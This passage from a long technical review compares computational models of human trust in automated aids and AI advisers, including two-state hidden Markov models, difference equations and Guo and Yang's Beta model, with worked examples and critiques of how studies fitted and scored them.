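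after right advice: r = 1, q = 0.05
after wrong advice: r = 0.85, q = 0

Any linear equation that keeps a single trust level between 0 and 1 has a two-state counterpart like this. The equation gives q when the trust level is 0 and r when it is 1.

In Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery-robot model, the person's choice also affects the next trust state. The derivation still holds because the choice depends only on the trust state and the type of delivery, so its effects can be averaged into r and q.

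No two-state model is equivalent to an equation with more than one memory, such as the three-state model with its running average of past trust. But the average of a mixed group of people, each with only two states, can behave similarly. If r − q is 0.5 for half the group and 0.9 for the other half, the average changes quickly at first and slowly later.

Psychologists who study learning have known for decades that averaging across individuals can hide sudden changes. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls William Estes's warning that infinitely many individual curves could produce the same average curve. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the average rises gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning in animals, traces the concern back to the 1930s and argues that group averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. *Revisiting Hebb* raises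 the same doubt about memory for repeated lists, where nearly every experiment shows gradual improvement after averaging over participants.

### Which individual data could separate the models

Averaging across a group loses information contained in each person's sequence of choices. Suppose that people accept advice whenever they are in high trust and refuse it otherwise. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.4, a person accepts with probability 0.9 after accepting and 0.4 after refusing. If everyone instead had a steady trust level of 0.8 and accepted with that probability, the chance of accepting would be the same after either choice.

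Lasting differences between people can produce a similar pattern. If half the group always accepts with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, the chance of acceptance is 0.83 after an acceptance and 0.69 after a refusal, although nobody's trust changes. Looking further back helps distinguish the two explanations, because the effect of an earlier answer in the two-state example halves with each case that passes, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, while the effect of lasting differences does not fade. Even so, a fading effect doesn't establish that trust moves in jumps, because trust that drifts gradually at random also makes nearby answers more alike than distant ones.

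Ratings collected after every case are better evidence. If a person has two trust states, their ratings should cluster around two values, whereas if their trust changes gradually, the ratings should pass through the values in between. The random variation in the ratings has to be small compared with the distance between the two values, or the clusters will merge.

Researchers can also align people's records at each person's largest change in rating, rather than at the first trial, before averaging them. A real jump then stays sharp in the average. But picking the largest change in a noisy record makes almost any record appear to contain a jump, so researchers need to apply the same method to simulated gradual data for comparison.

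Evidence that trust moves in jumps would not show that it has only two states. Someone who revises their trust only occasionally could go from 0.9 to 0.7 and later to 0.55, never returning to an earlier level. In a high-low model, the person keeps returning to the same two states.

### How people learn an aid's reliability

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared gradual and stepwise models using each person's judgement of the aid's reliability after every case. Perceived reliability is narrower than trust but is one of its most important parts.

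The data came from three earlier experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, participants chose one of six types, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. They then used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Of the 260 participants, the researchers excluded 20 who seemed not to be taking the judgements seriously.

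The remaining 240 people were spread over eight conditions with 120 or 160 ships each. The aid's reliability changed without warning in seven of the conditions:

- In the first experiment, it started at 90 or 60 per cent and changed to 75 per cent after 40 ships.
- In the second, it alternated between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships, starting with either value, or stayed at 75 per cent.
- In the third, it started at 90 per cent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for 40 ships, and then returned to 90 per cent.

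Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each person's judgements. The main ones were:

- *Delta rule*: the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, as in the simplest difference equation for trust.
- *Two-kernel delta rule*: the person keeps a slow and a fast estimate, both of which follow the delta rule. They report the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one.
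- *"If it ain't broke"*: the person keeps an estimate until there is enough evidence against it, then decides whether the aid has changed. If so, they form a new estimate using only the cases since the change.
- *Fixed-reliability Bayesian model*: the person assumes that the aid's reliability never changes and gives all past cases equal weight.

In three other models, people recall a few past cases instead of keeping an estimate, and in a fourth they learn nothing.

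The researchers compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The two-kernel delta rule did best in seven of the eight conditions, and a memory model beat it in the eighth because of a single unusual participant. The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but it couldn't reproduce both the strong effect of the latest outcome and the slower effect of the aid's overall reliability.

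The winning model is only partly gradual. In the condition that started at 90 per cent, the average fitted values were a starting estimate of 0.78, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. A person with these values who sees two errors and then a correct answer would give these judgements:

| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.757 | 0.507 | 0.757 |
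| Error | 0.734 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Correct | 0.742 | 0.564 | 0.742 |

The judgement drops by more than 40 points after the second error and recovers after one correct answer, although a fixed rule updates both estimates after every case. A researcher who saw only the judgements might conclude that the person had lost trust and regained it.

The best model also varied widely between participants, 83 per cent of whom had a clear best model. Among those participants, one of the two delta rules was best for 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the condition, the "if it ain't broke" model for 9 to 37 per cent, and the model without learning for 7 to 47 per cent. The share for the model without learning was highest where reliability fell only from 90 to 70 per cent. The fixed-reliability Bayesian model was best for at most 9 per cent in any condition.

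The design may have favoured gradual models. The slider returned to 50 before each judgement, so participants had to place it again even if their opinion hadn't changed. The "if it ain't broke" model also has two more parameters than the two-kernel delta rule, which adds about 10 points to its BIC penalty per person, so the comparison would clearly favour the two-kernel rule for anyone the two models fitted equally well. Strickland and colleagues add that studies supporting stepwise learning usually give each person thousands of cases, and that experienced operators may revise their opinion of an aid only after something notable happens.

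### How reporting can create false steps

Trust ratings can jump even when a person's trust changes gradually, because the person may move the rating slider only occasionally. Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 90 to 50 per cent, and a user's private estimate of it moves 3 per cent of the way towards each outcome. The user moves the slider only when it is at least 10 points away from that estimate. Ignoring random variation, the user leaves the slider at 90 for nine cases, moves it to about 80 at the tenth, and doesn't move it again until the 24th, when it goes to 69.

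Rounding has a similar effect. If someone answers only in multiples of 10, a change in trust from 74 to 76 appears as a jump from 70 to 80, while a change from 76 to 84 doesn't appear at all.

In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) tested whether the effort of answering affects how often people change their estimates. Their 60 participants watched a computer draw 2,000 rings from a box, one at a time, and estimated the percentage of blue rings after each draw. The true percentage rose and fell smoothly. In the high-effort version, participants had to drag a slider and then click a button to change an estimate, but only had to click to keep it. In the low-effort version, the slider followed the mouse. The researchers also told half the participants that the contents of the box might change.

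The average number of draws between changes of estimate was:

| | Told the box might change | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| High effort | 10.1 | 39.6 |

Two people who went more than 100 draws between changes raised the highest figure, but effort clearly mattered. The same smooth process produced the draws for everyone, so stepwise answers are poor evidence that people's beliefs change in jumps.

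However, the results don't show that every step is false. Even when changing an estimate took little effort and participants had been warned, they kept the same estimate for five draws on average. Forsgren and colleagues also suggest that when changing an estimate takes effort, people may infer from the task's design that they need to do it only occasionally, which could affect their learning as well as their answers. Britt Lab's *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024) likewise reports that some people update on nearly every trial and others rarely.

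Comparing models can help when the shape of people's answers is misleading. In an earlier paper whose title also begins *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2020) compared stepwise models with models that update after every trial. The latter best described behaviour across eight datasets from three laboratories, including data that other researchers had used as evidence for stepwise learning.

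### Whether beliefs move, and how far

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) separates whether a reported belief changes from how far it moves when it does. The paper reanalyses data from 240 people who used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each task. In each trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct and then reported, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

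Of the 7,200 reported changes in belief, 67.3 per cent were exactly zero and 76.4 per cent were smaller than 5 points. The researchers compared the changes with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's initial belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases. On average, reports moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494, where 1 means equal movement), but those that changed moved nearly as far (0.949).

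An average that looks like weak learning by everyone could therefore come from a mixture of full updates and no updates. Leaving out the zeros raises the slope whatever caused them, so the higher slope doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they decide to learn. Biswas and colleagues use it only to describe the data.

People were more likely to change their reports when the outcome surprised them more. For someone who gives the AI an 80 per cent chance of being correct, an error is a surprise of 0.8 and a success is a surprise of 0.2. In the fitted model, this difference multiplies the odds of a changed report by about 2.2. Among changed reports that started from the same belief, those that followed a success ended about 19 points higher than those that followed a failure.

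Many reports of zero change may be due to rounding, because the benchmark often moves very little. If a person starts with a belief of 70 per cent and gives it the weight of ten earlier cases, one success raises it by 2.7 points and one failure lowers it by 6.4. By the tenth trial, a success raises a belief of 70 per cent by about 1.5 points and a failure lowers it by 3.5. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10 would often report no change even if they followed the benchmark perfectly.

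Biswas and colleagues fitted models of this kind to each person's ten reports in each task. Three of them separate the belief from the report:

- *Threshold*: the report stays the same until the belief is far enough away, then jumps to it.
- *Coarse*: the report is the belief rounded to the nearest multiple of some number.
- *Sticky*: the report moves only part of the way from its last value to the belief.

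In the threshold and coarse models, a person's belief changes gradually, but their report of it changes in steps. The coarse model predicted no change in 67.2 per cent of reports, close to the 66.7 per cent observed in the sequences used for this comparison. The Bayesian benchmark without rounding predicted no change in only 4.9 per cent.

When the researchers compared the models on whole sequences, a model with no updating was still best for the largest share, 35.5 per cent. A gradual model with different learning rates for good and bad news was best for 26.1 per cent, and the threshold model for 5 per cent. This method is unreliable for classifying individuals. When the researchers simulated ten-trial sequences from each model and refitted all the models, they correctly identified the model without updating 60 per cent of the time, the threshold model 48 per cent and the coarse model only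 4 per cent.

Some people seem consistently reluctant to change their reports. The model without updating fit best in all three tasks for 42 of the 240 participants, and in none of the tasks for 125. People who never changed a report had seen feedback about as surprising as everyone else's, so they didn't simply have less to learn. By the end of a task, their beliefs were on average 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the others. Either a fixed belief or a fixed habit of answering could explain this.

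People's choices could help tell these explanations apart. The original analysis of the data, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that people who believed more strongly in the AI's accuracy were more likely to delegate decisions to it. If someone keeps reporting 70 but becomes less willing to use the AI after several errors, their belief has probably changed. Testing this requires a model that fits reports and choices together, which Biswas and colleagues leave to future work.

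### How much data the models need

The armour model by Akash and colleagues has 27 free parameters for trust. Twenty-four are probabilities of reaching high trust, one from each of the two trust states for each of 12 combinations of inputs. Two more are the probabilities of agreement in each state, and the last is the probability of starting in high trust. The trust equation that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted to each driver has only three coefficients.

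Akash and colleagues pooled 196 people's answers to get 8,820 choices, or about 327 per parameter. One person provided only 45 choices, or fewer than two per parameter, and would have seen a light-armour recommendation after an error at high transparency only about twice. That is too few times to estimate its effect on high trust, let alone on low trust as well. Pooling solves this problem only if the same probabilities apply to everyone. The researchers also treated each mission as a separate sequence, so in the model someone who lost all trust in one mission starts the next with the same chance of high trust as everyone else.

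The two-state model has 27 parameters and the driving equation has three, mostly because the two-state model has more inputs. The driving equation has one input, the construction zone. A two-state model with one such input would need seven parameters: four for transitions, two for behaviour and one for the starting state. To predict a choice, the driving equation also needs a starting value and a threshold, which bring its total to five. A difference equation with a separate slope and constant for each of the armour game's 12 input combinations would have 24 coefficients, as many as the two-state model has transition probabilities.

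Continuous equations have fewer parameters mainly because they add restrictions. In Jeevanandam and Jain's equation, for example, a construction zone changes the level towards which trust moves but not how fast it moves. If that restriction is wrong for some drivers, having few parameters is no advantage.

Ratings also contain more information than choices. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, which gives 21 possible answers instead of two. But researchers have to ask for ratings, and in this study they paused the simulation at intersections to do so.

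Even three coefficients can be hard to estimate. The fitted carry-over of trust from one second to the next was close to 1, so small errors in it have large effects on trust in the long run. For example, with a constant of 0.004 and no construction, trust settles at 0.80 if the carry-over is 0.995 and at 1 if it is 0.996.

Choosing between models usually takes more data than fitting one. Strickland and colleagues had at least 120 judgements per person and could identify which model was clearly best for most people, while the ten-trial sequences in the AI study were too short to do this reliably.

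### Is the trust state only another name for compliance?

In the armour model, people in the high-trust state agree with the robot about 98 per cent of the time, and people in the low-trust state almost never do. A critic could object that the hidden state therefore adds nothing to the observed answers. If the two probabilities were exactly 100 and 0 per cent, the state would be identical to the answer, and the model would give the chance that someone agrees based on their last answer and the current inputs.

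The small remaining uncertainty matters only when a loss of trust is rare. Suppose a person is certainly in high trust and then refuses a recommendation. If high trust normally persists with probability 0.9, the chance that it has persisted despite the refusal is only 16 per cent. If it normally persists with probability 0.99, the chance is 68 per cent, so under the model the refusal is more likely a slip than a change of mind. The state differs much from the latest answer only in the second case.

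The model's transitions are useful, but they would be equally useful if its state were only compliance. They describe how the recommendation, the last outcome and the transparency level change the chance that a person who has been agreeing will continue to agree. Compliance alone doesn't reveal this, and a designer can use it to choose what the robot should show.

The transitions also help test whether the state behaves like trust. In the averaged equation, r − q measures how much of the present state carries over to the next case. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the probability q of moving from low to high trust was above 0.91. Since r can't be greater than 1, r − q must be less than 0.09, so people's earlier state had almost no effect on their next one. An attitude that builds up with experience should persist more than this, so the objection is largely correct in these cases.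 The state seems to reflect mainly people's willingness to take the safe option.

A stronger defence would need evidence from outside the compliance data. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only compliance, so no other behaviour can correct the model's estimate. Researchers could compare the model with one that uses the last answer directly and has no hidden state. If the hidden-state model predicted new people's choices better, its hidden state would contain information from earlier answers. Researchers could also compare the model's trust estimates with trust ratings that weren't used for fitting. This check was moderately successful in the studies of the penguin game and the delivery robot.

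The objection is weaker for the robot that collects objects from shelves, because a hidden trust state is most informative when it clearly affects behaviour without determining it. Supervisors with low trust often let this robot continue, so the model has to combine several responses to estimate their trust state reliably.

The same objection can apply to continuous models. The trust level in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* is an average of yes-or-no answers, so it is close to a compliance rate even though it changes smoothly.

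## Which models fit better on the same data

Guo and Yang's model predicts trust ratings with an average RMSE of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. *TIP* (2023) describes a model of trust in teams of several people and robots, with an RMSE of 0.057 for one robot and 0.082 for another. These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the two models, because Guo and Yang predicted each rating before their model received it, while the *TIP* figures are fitting errors, calculated on the same ratings that the researchers used to choose each person's parameters.

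A model's error can change greatly when it predicts data it wasn't fitted to. For one of Jeevanandam and Jain's drivers, the RMSE for trust was 0.018 when they fitted the model to the whole drive, but 0.121 when they fitted it to the first half and predicted the second. Accuracy for use of the automation fell from 91 to 41 per cent. For another driver, the trust error fell from 0.074 to 0.059 on the unseen half, and accuracy rose from 89 to 100 per cent. A fixed correction therefore can't turn a fitting error into an estimate of how well a model predicts.

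Models that predict choices are scored on other scales, such as the AUC of 0.72 for players' use of the penguin assistant, and these scores cannot be converted into an RMSE. Averaging also makes some models look more accurate, including the obstacle-sensor model, which has a fit of about 80 per cent. Mangalindan and colleagues averaged ratings over groups of three trials, which reduces independent random variation by about 42 per cent.

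Some researchers also correct their model with new trust ratings during the test. Guo and Yang did this every ten trials, so their model never predicted far ahead without correction. Jeevanandam and Jain started from a driver's first ratings and predicted trust for the rest of the drive without correction. An RMSE of 0.1 without corrections may therefore be a better result than 0.07 with them.

Some people's trust is easier to predict than others'. The RMSE for one driver's trust is 0.0002. Drivers answered in steps of 5 points out of 100, and a smooth curve could hardly follow changing answers that closely. This driver almost certainly gave the same answer every time. A study with many such people will have low errors whatever model it uses.

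Running several models on one dataset removes most of these differences. The comparison is fair if the models receive the same information, adapt to individuals to the same degree and are tested on the same unseen data. *TIP* compares a model in which trust spreads between teammates with a version that includes only a person's own experience of a robot. The simpler version had higher errors, 0.085 and 0.107, but both versions' errors were measured on the data used to fit them rather than on unseen data, so they don't show that trust really spreads between teammates.

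### The Beta model

Guo and Yang treat each trust rating as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and the model updates them after each case:

after right advice: α increases by ws
after wrong advice: β increases by wf
predicted trust = α / (α + β)

α works like a weighted count of good experiences and β like a weighted count of bad ones. Each person has four parameters: the starting values of α and β, and the weights ws and wf.

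Suppose ws is 2 and wf is 5. A new user with α = 6 and β = 4 has a predicted trust of 0.60, which rises to 0.67 after correct advice or falls to 0.40 after wrong advice. An experienced user with α = 60 and β = 40 starts at the same 0.60, but trust rises only to 0.61 or falls to 0.57. The model can therefore represent two people who report the same trust but react differently because one has more experience with the aid.

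Rearranging the formula gives the change in trust, T, directly:

after right advice: next T = T + [ws / (α + β + ws)] × (1 − T)
after wrong advice: next T = T − [wf / (α + β + wf)] × T

The Beta model's update has the same form as the minimal difference equation for trust, except that both fractions shrink as experience accumulates. The model therefore belongs with the continuous models, even though it describes ratings with probabilities.

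If the aid's reliability, r, is constant, trust settles at:

r × ws / [r × ws + (1 − r) × wf]

With the weights above, the formula predicts that trust will settle at 0.48 for an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, 0.62 at 80 per cent and 0.78 at 90 per cent. If the weights were equal, trust would settle at the aid's actual reliability. The final ratings in Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment would match the formula if wrong advice weighed 1.4 to 2 times as much as right advice, assuming that trust had settled by the fortieth trial.

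The weights also determine when the negativity bias appears. For an experienced user with these weights, a failure changes trust more than a success does when trust is above about 0.29. Below that level, a success has the larger effect because there is so little trust left to lose.

Multiplying all four parameters by ten leaves predicted trust unchanged but changes the predicted spread of ratings around it. The standard deviation is about 0.15 for the new user above and 0.05 for the experienced one. Under the model, people's ratings therefore become steadier as they gain experience, which is wrong for anyone whose ratings keep swinging.

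### Learning a new user's parameters

Ten ratings are few for estimating four parameters, so Guo and Yang also used data from earlier users:

1. For each earlier user, find the four values that make that person's ratings most probable.
2. Use the results to estimate how common each value is.
3. For the new user, find values that make their ratings probable and are also common among earlier users.
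4. Repeat the third step whenever the new user gives another rating.

The fitted starting value of α was higher than that of β on average, which suggests that people generally began with a favourable attitude to the drones. For most people, wf was larger than ws.

A longer training period helped only a little. The average RMSE was 0.076 when the model received a new user's first 5 ratings, 0.072 with 10, 0.071 with 20 and 0.068 with 40. Some of this improvement may come from the scoring, because with 40 training ratings the researchers scored only the last 60 trials, when most people's trust was steadier. Asking for ratings more often during the task reduced the error much more, so a person's recent ratings seem to be more useful than a long record of their early ones.

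### The Beta model against two older models

Guo and Yang compared their model with Lee and Moray's equation and OPTIMo on the ratings of the same 39 people:

| Model | Average RMSE | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Lee and Moray's equation | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 | 0.080 |

The Beta model's error was 29 per cent lower than that of Lee and Moray's equation and 48 per cent lower than OPTIMo's. Both differences were statistically significant. Guo and Yang suggest two reasons. The older models use linear rules, so a failure has the same effect early and late in the session, whereas most people's ratings varied at first and then settled. The older models can also predict trust below 0 or above 1, and researchers then have to replace the prediction with 0 or 1.

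To give all three models the same information, Guo and Yang modified the older ones to use only the drones' record of successes and failures. This removed the supervisor's interventions, which OPTIMo needs to correct its drift. Xu's own test gave OPTIMo the interventions, and its error was half that of Lee and Moray's equation fitted to each person. Which of these two models fits better therefore depends on the information they receive. Guo and Yang's result is evidence against OPTIMo's trust equation, rather than against OPTIMo as Xu designed it.

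Guo and Yang scored all three models on the same trials, but they don't explain how they fitted the older two. They trained the Beta model on data from 38 other people and updated its parameters after every tenth trial. If they did neither for the older models, some of the Beta model's advantage comes from being better fitted to each person rather than from a better equation. Fitting Lee and Moray's equation the same way would show how much.

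The comparison also omits a simple baseline, such as a rule that repeats the person's last rating. Because most people's trust settled during the task, this rule might have predicted the next nine ratings quite well.

### Three types of user

Guo and Yang call the people whose ratings followed the model "Bayesian decision makers", to distinguish them from the oscillators and disbelievers. They measured how low a person's ratings were by the average logarithm of those ratings, which separates out the four participants who almost always gave very low ones.

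The Beta model's good fit to the Bayesian decision makers is unsurprising, since its own error helped to define the groups. The groups do show that the model fails for oscillators, whose ratings keep swinging while it predicts smaller and smaller changes. Guo and Yang did not test a model with two trust states, which might describe some oscillators better because it allows repeated jumps however long a person has used the aid.

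They acknowledge four limitations of their work:

- The model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant.
- It treats the four parameters as independent, although a person who reacts strongly to failures may also react strongly to successes. Guo and Yang made this assumption because their dataset was small.
- It requires each result to be either a success or a failure, and to be available straight after the task.
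- Participants completed all 100 trials in a short period, about an hour including practice and a break.

### Other comparisons between continuous models

The Beta model has also been on the losing side. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, compared it with a version that updates trust 20 times during each task instead of once at the end. A robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle to a target. The new version used a score for each movement, which the robot had learned from a person's demonstrations, so it could lower its trust estimate as soon as the arm came too close to the obstacle. The researchers wrote their own program for Guo and Yang's model because the original code wasn't available, and fitted both versions with the same method. These were the errors in five test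 runs, in percentage points:

| Run | Reported trust | Original Beta model | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate distrust | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Moderate distrust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High distrust | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | High distrust | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | High distrust | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The new version did better in the last three runs, after the robot began to fail. The original model's estimate fell by only about half a point per run from the third to the fifth. However, all the ratings came from one man who had worked with robots, and they took only two values. Repeating his previous rating would have given exactly the right answer in runs 2, 4 and 5, although neither model received his ratings during the test. The new version also had more parameters and much more information about each run. The result suggests that details of the robot's movements can help, but five runs with one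 person can't show that the new equation is better.

In a larger comparison, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* tested whether a model of trust needs more than one memory. It fitted two versions of its equation to each participant's data, one predicting trust from its last value and the other from its last two values. The two versions made similar predictions for every participant. In the longer equation, one part of any disturbance faded slowly, while the other shrank by more than 90 per cent in a single step. If trust had a second slow memory, such as the running average in the three-state model, that other part should have faded slowly too.

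Strickland and colleagues found the opposite for perceived reliability, where models combining a fast and a slow estimate usually fit better than models with a single estimate. How people reported their judgements may explain some of the disagreement. Strickland's participants gave a new judgement after every case. The people supervising the search robots reported changes in steps of 5 percentage points, at moments they mostly chose themselves, so brief reactions to a single event could easily have gone unreported.

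Biswas and colleagues compared the most models, fitting 18 rules to people's reported beliefs about an AI system. Thirteen predicted a whole ten-trial sequence from a person's starting belief. Among these, a difference equation with separate learning rates for good and bad news was best for 171 of 656 sequences, while the same equation with a single rate was best for 28. This supports using different coefficients for successes and failures. The standard Bayesian rule, the Beta model with equal weights for right and wrong answers, was best for 6. None of the 13 rules was a Beta model with a heavier weight for wrong answers, so this result doesn't count against Guo and Yang's version.

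The other five rules used the person's actual previous report as an input to each prediction. When all 18 rules were compared, the equation with two learning rates fit best on 88 sequences, down from 171. A rule that responds differently to feedback early and late in the sequence fit best on 101, more than any other rule that allows beliefs to change. Both comparisons used the same people and answers, so the ranking changed only because the second included rules with extra information. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the five rules as a separate check. They also scored every rule on the data they had fitted it to, penalizing extra parameters rather than testing on unseen data.

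### A hidden Markov model against a trust equation

None of these comparisons includes a model with discrete trust states. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, come closest to testing the two families against each other. Their online participants read profiles listing seven facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After five practice profiles without help, they judged 20 more with recommendations from an AI model, which was right on 15. After each profile, they learned whether their answer was correct.

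Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group. The researchers varied the penalty to study the effect of higher stakes. The final data came from 245 people who passed an attention check, 127 in the low-penalty group and 118 in the high-penalty group.

Li and colleagues call accepting a recommendation "reliance", although it is compliance in the usual narrower sense. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, so some of those who accepted it would probably have chosen the same answer anyway.

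They fitted a hidden Markov model with inputs, made up of three parts:

- *Starting trust* depends on the person's background, which they reported in a survey, and on the first profile and the stakes.
- *Changes in trust* depend on the present state, the new profile, the stakes and what happened last time. There are four possible outcomes, since the AI may have been right or wrong and the person may have accepted or rejected its advice.
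- *The choice* depends on the trust state, but also directly on the profile, the stakes and the last outcome.

Li and colleagues tried models with two to six trust states and chose three, which gave the best balance of fit and complexity. They labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted advice.

The rivals were of three kinds:

- *Direct predictors*: logistic regression, a method that combines many decision trees (XGBoost) and a neural network for sequences (LSTM). They predicted the choice from the person's background, the profile, the stakes and the last outcome, without a trust state.
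- *A cost-benefit model*: this estimates the AI's accuracy from past cases, giving recent ones more weight, and compares the expected points for accepting and rejecting its advice.
- *ExpTrust*: this is an adapted version of the three-state difference equation from *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*. The person's background determines the expectation bias, and an S-shaped curve turns trust into a chance of accepting advice.

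The researchers divided the participants into five groups and used the same groups to test every model. They fitted each model to four groups, predicted the choices of the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group's choices.

### Group averages and individual choices

Li and colleagues first predicted the share of people who would accept advice on each of the 20 profiles. The hidden Markov model and ExpTrust both came closer to the actual shares than the other models, and in some cases ExpTrust was about as accurate as the hidden Markov model. One would expect this if the two differ mainly in how they represent individuals, since a linear equation and a model with discrete states can produce the same average.

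The hidden Markov model was better at predicting how people reacted to experience. After each of the four possible outcomes, its predicted acceptance rates were the closest to the real ones.

The hidden Markov model also predicted individual choices best, and ExpTrust did significantly worse. Li and colleagues measured this with the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to acceptances and rejections, so a rule that always predicts acceptance scores badly. As a baseline, they included a rule that predicted acceptance at random, at the overall rate in the fitted data. They plot the scores but don't list them, so the size of the hidden Markov model's advantage is hard to state precisely.

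### Why the hidden Markov model may have won

The two trust models received slightly different information. In the hidden Markov model, changes in trust depend on the profile and the stakes, but ExpTrust updates trust only from the last outcome, past trust and the person's background. This difference may not matter much, since removing the profile and stakes from the hidden Markov model's changes in trust hurt its predictions less than removing the last outcome did. However, Li and colleagues do not say whether this reduced version would still have beaten ExpTrust.

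The hidden Markov model is also much more flexible. If each trust state has its own regression and each fact in the profile needs just one coefficient, the model needs 72 coefficients just to describe changes in trust. ExpTrust's trust equation has four rates, plus weights for the last outcome and the person's background. Because the researchers tested both models on people whose data weren't used to fit them, the extra coefficients can't have helped merely by fitting random variation. They may have helped by letting the same outcome affect people with low and high trust differently. A difference equation could do this too if its coefficients changed with the trust level.

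A third difference is how the models use a person's choices. If someone in the high-trust state unexpectedly rejects good advice, the hidden Markov model can revise its estimate of their trust, including their trust on earlier profiles. ExpTrust only calculates the next trust level from its equation. A fairer comparison would use a version of ExpTrust that adds a Kalman filter or a similar method to correct the trust estimate after each choice.

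Neither model had person-specific parameters, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But it doesn't isolate whether trust is better represented as a level or as a few states. The model that fit better had three ordered states rather than the usual two, which makes it a little more like a continuous model.

### What the three trust states represent

The fitted states behave partly as one would expect of trust. With high stakes, people were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the same state, depending on the state. Accepting correct advice helped people keep the trust they already had. Compared with accepting wrong advice, it made people with medium trust 11.5 percentage points less likely to fall to low trust, and people with high trust 14.9 points more likely to keep high trust.

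People in the low-trust state were 19.3 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice, and 23.4 points less likely to move to medium trust. This is strange, because good advice should help people leave the low-trust state if it really represents trust. After rejecting advice, they were 9.9 points more likely to move to medium trust if the AI proved right than if it proved wrong, which makes more sense.

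One possible explanation is that the last outcome also affects the choice directly. Removing that direct effect significantly worsened the predictions. The model may therefore split people's reaction to an outcome between the trust state and the choice in a way that predicts well but doesn't match their attitudes. Li and colleagues could not check this because participants did not rate their trust. Their result shows that the model predicts compliance well, but it is weaker evidence that the model describes trust.

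### The missing test of a two-state POMDP

A search of preprints, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no study that fitted a two-state POMDP and a difference equation to data from the same people. One may exist in journals or conference proceedings. In their paper on the armour game, Akash and colleagues compare what each kind of model can represent, but not how well each predicts. Jeevanandam and Jain classify earlier models of both kinds in their 2025 paper, but don't run any of them on their drivers' data.

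Li and colleagues' experiment is only a partial substitute, mainly because their model has three states and uses the details of each profile. Its success with income predictions doesn't show that the armour model, with two states and 12 combinations of inputs, would beat a well-fitted equation. The experiment also had no actions for an algorithm to choose, but that makes little difference to a test of prediction.

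The Beta model and Li's hidden Markov model each predicted better than the models they were compared with, but on different tasks. Guo and Yang predicted later trust ratings from people who had already given some, while Li and colleagues predicted the choices of people who had not yet made any. Testing both models on the same data would require both ratings and choices. It would also require a rule for converting the Beta model's trust values into choices and another for converting the hidden Markov model's states into ratings.

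Such a test would also need long records. In Biswas and colleagues' ten-trial simulations, their method correctly identified the equation with two learning rates only 40 per cent of the time. The penguin game produced both ratings and choices, but had only ten rounds. The shelf experiment is more promising, with 71 trials per student, but the students rated their trust only after each shelf. Its data would be better for testing predictions of the next choice than for finding out whether trust changed gradually between ratings.

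## How the models behave when the task changes

Designers most want to use trust models where nobody has collected trust data yet, such as with a new aid or a new group of users. When researchers apply a fitted model to a new scenario, the old parameter values may predict people's trust about as well as newly fitted ones would. Otherwise, the equations may work with new values, or there may be no values that reproduce what people do. The outcome depends partly on whether the change is in the aid's reliability, the type and consequences of its errors, the task or the people.

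### Three models that agree at 70 per cent reliability

Suppose that researchers have studied only an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, and that three models all predict that average trust will settle at about 0.61:

- *Two-state model*: after a success, the chance of being in high trust next is 0.95 for someone in high trust and 0.3 for someone in low trust. After a failure, the chances are 0.6 and 0.1.
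- *Linear equation*: trust settles at 0.8 × reliability + 0.048. The three-state equation gives this result if its expectation bias is 0.24 and its other coefficients are those of the earlier worked example.
- *Beta model*: a failure has 1.504 times the weight of a success.

In the two-state model, average trust is the share of people in high trust. At 70 per cent reliability it settles at:

chance of staying in high trust: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845
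chance of moving up from low trust: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24
long-run share in high trust: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.155) = 0.61

With the same parameters, the models make these predictions for other aids:

| Reliability | Two-state model | Linear equation | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
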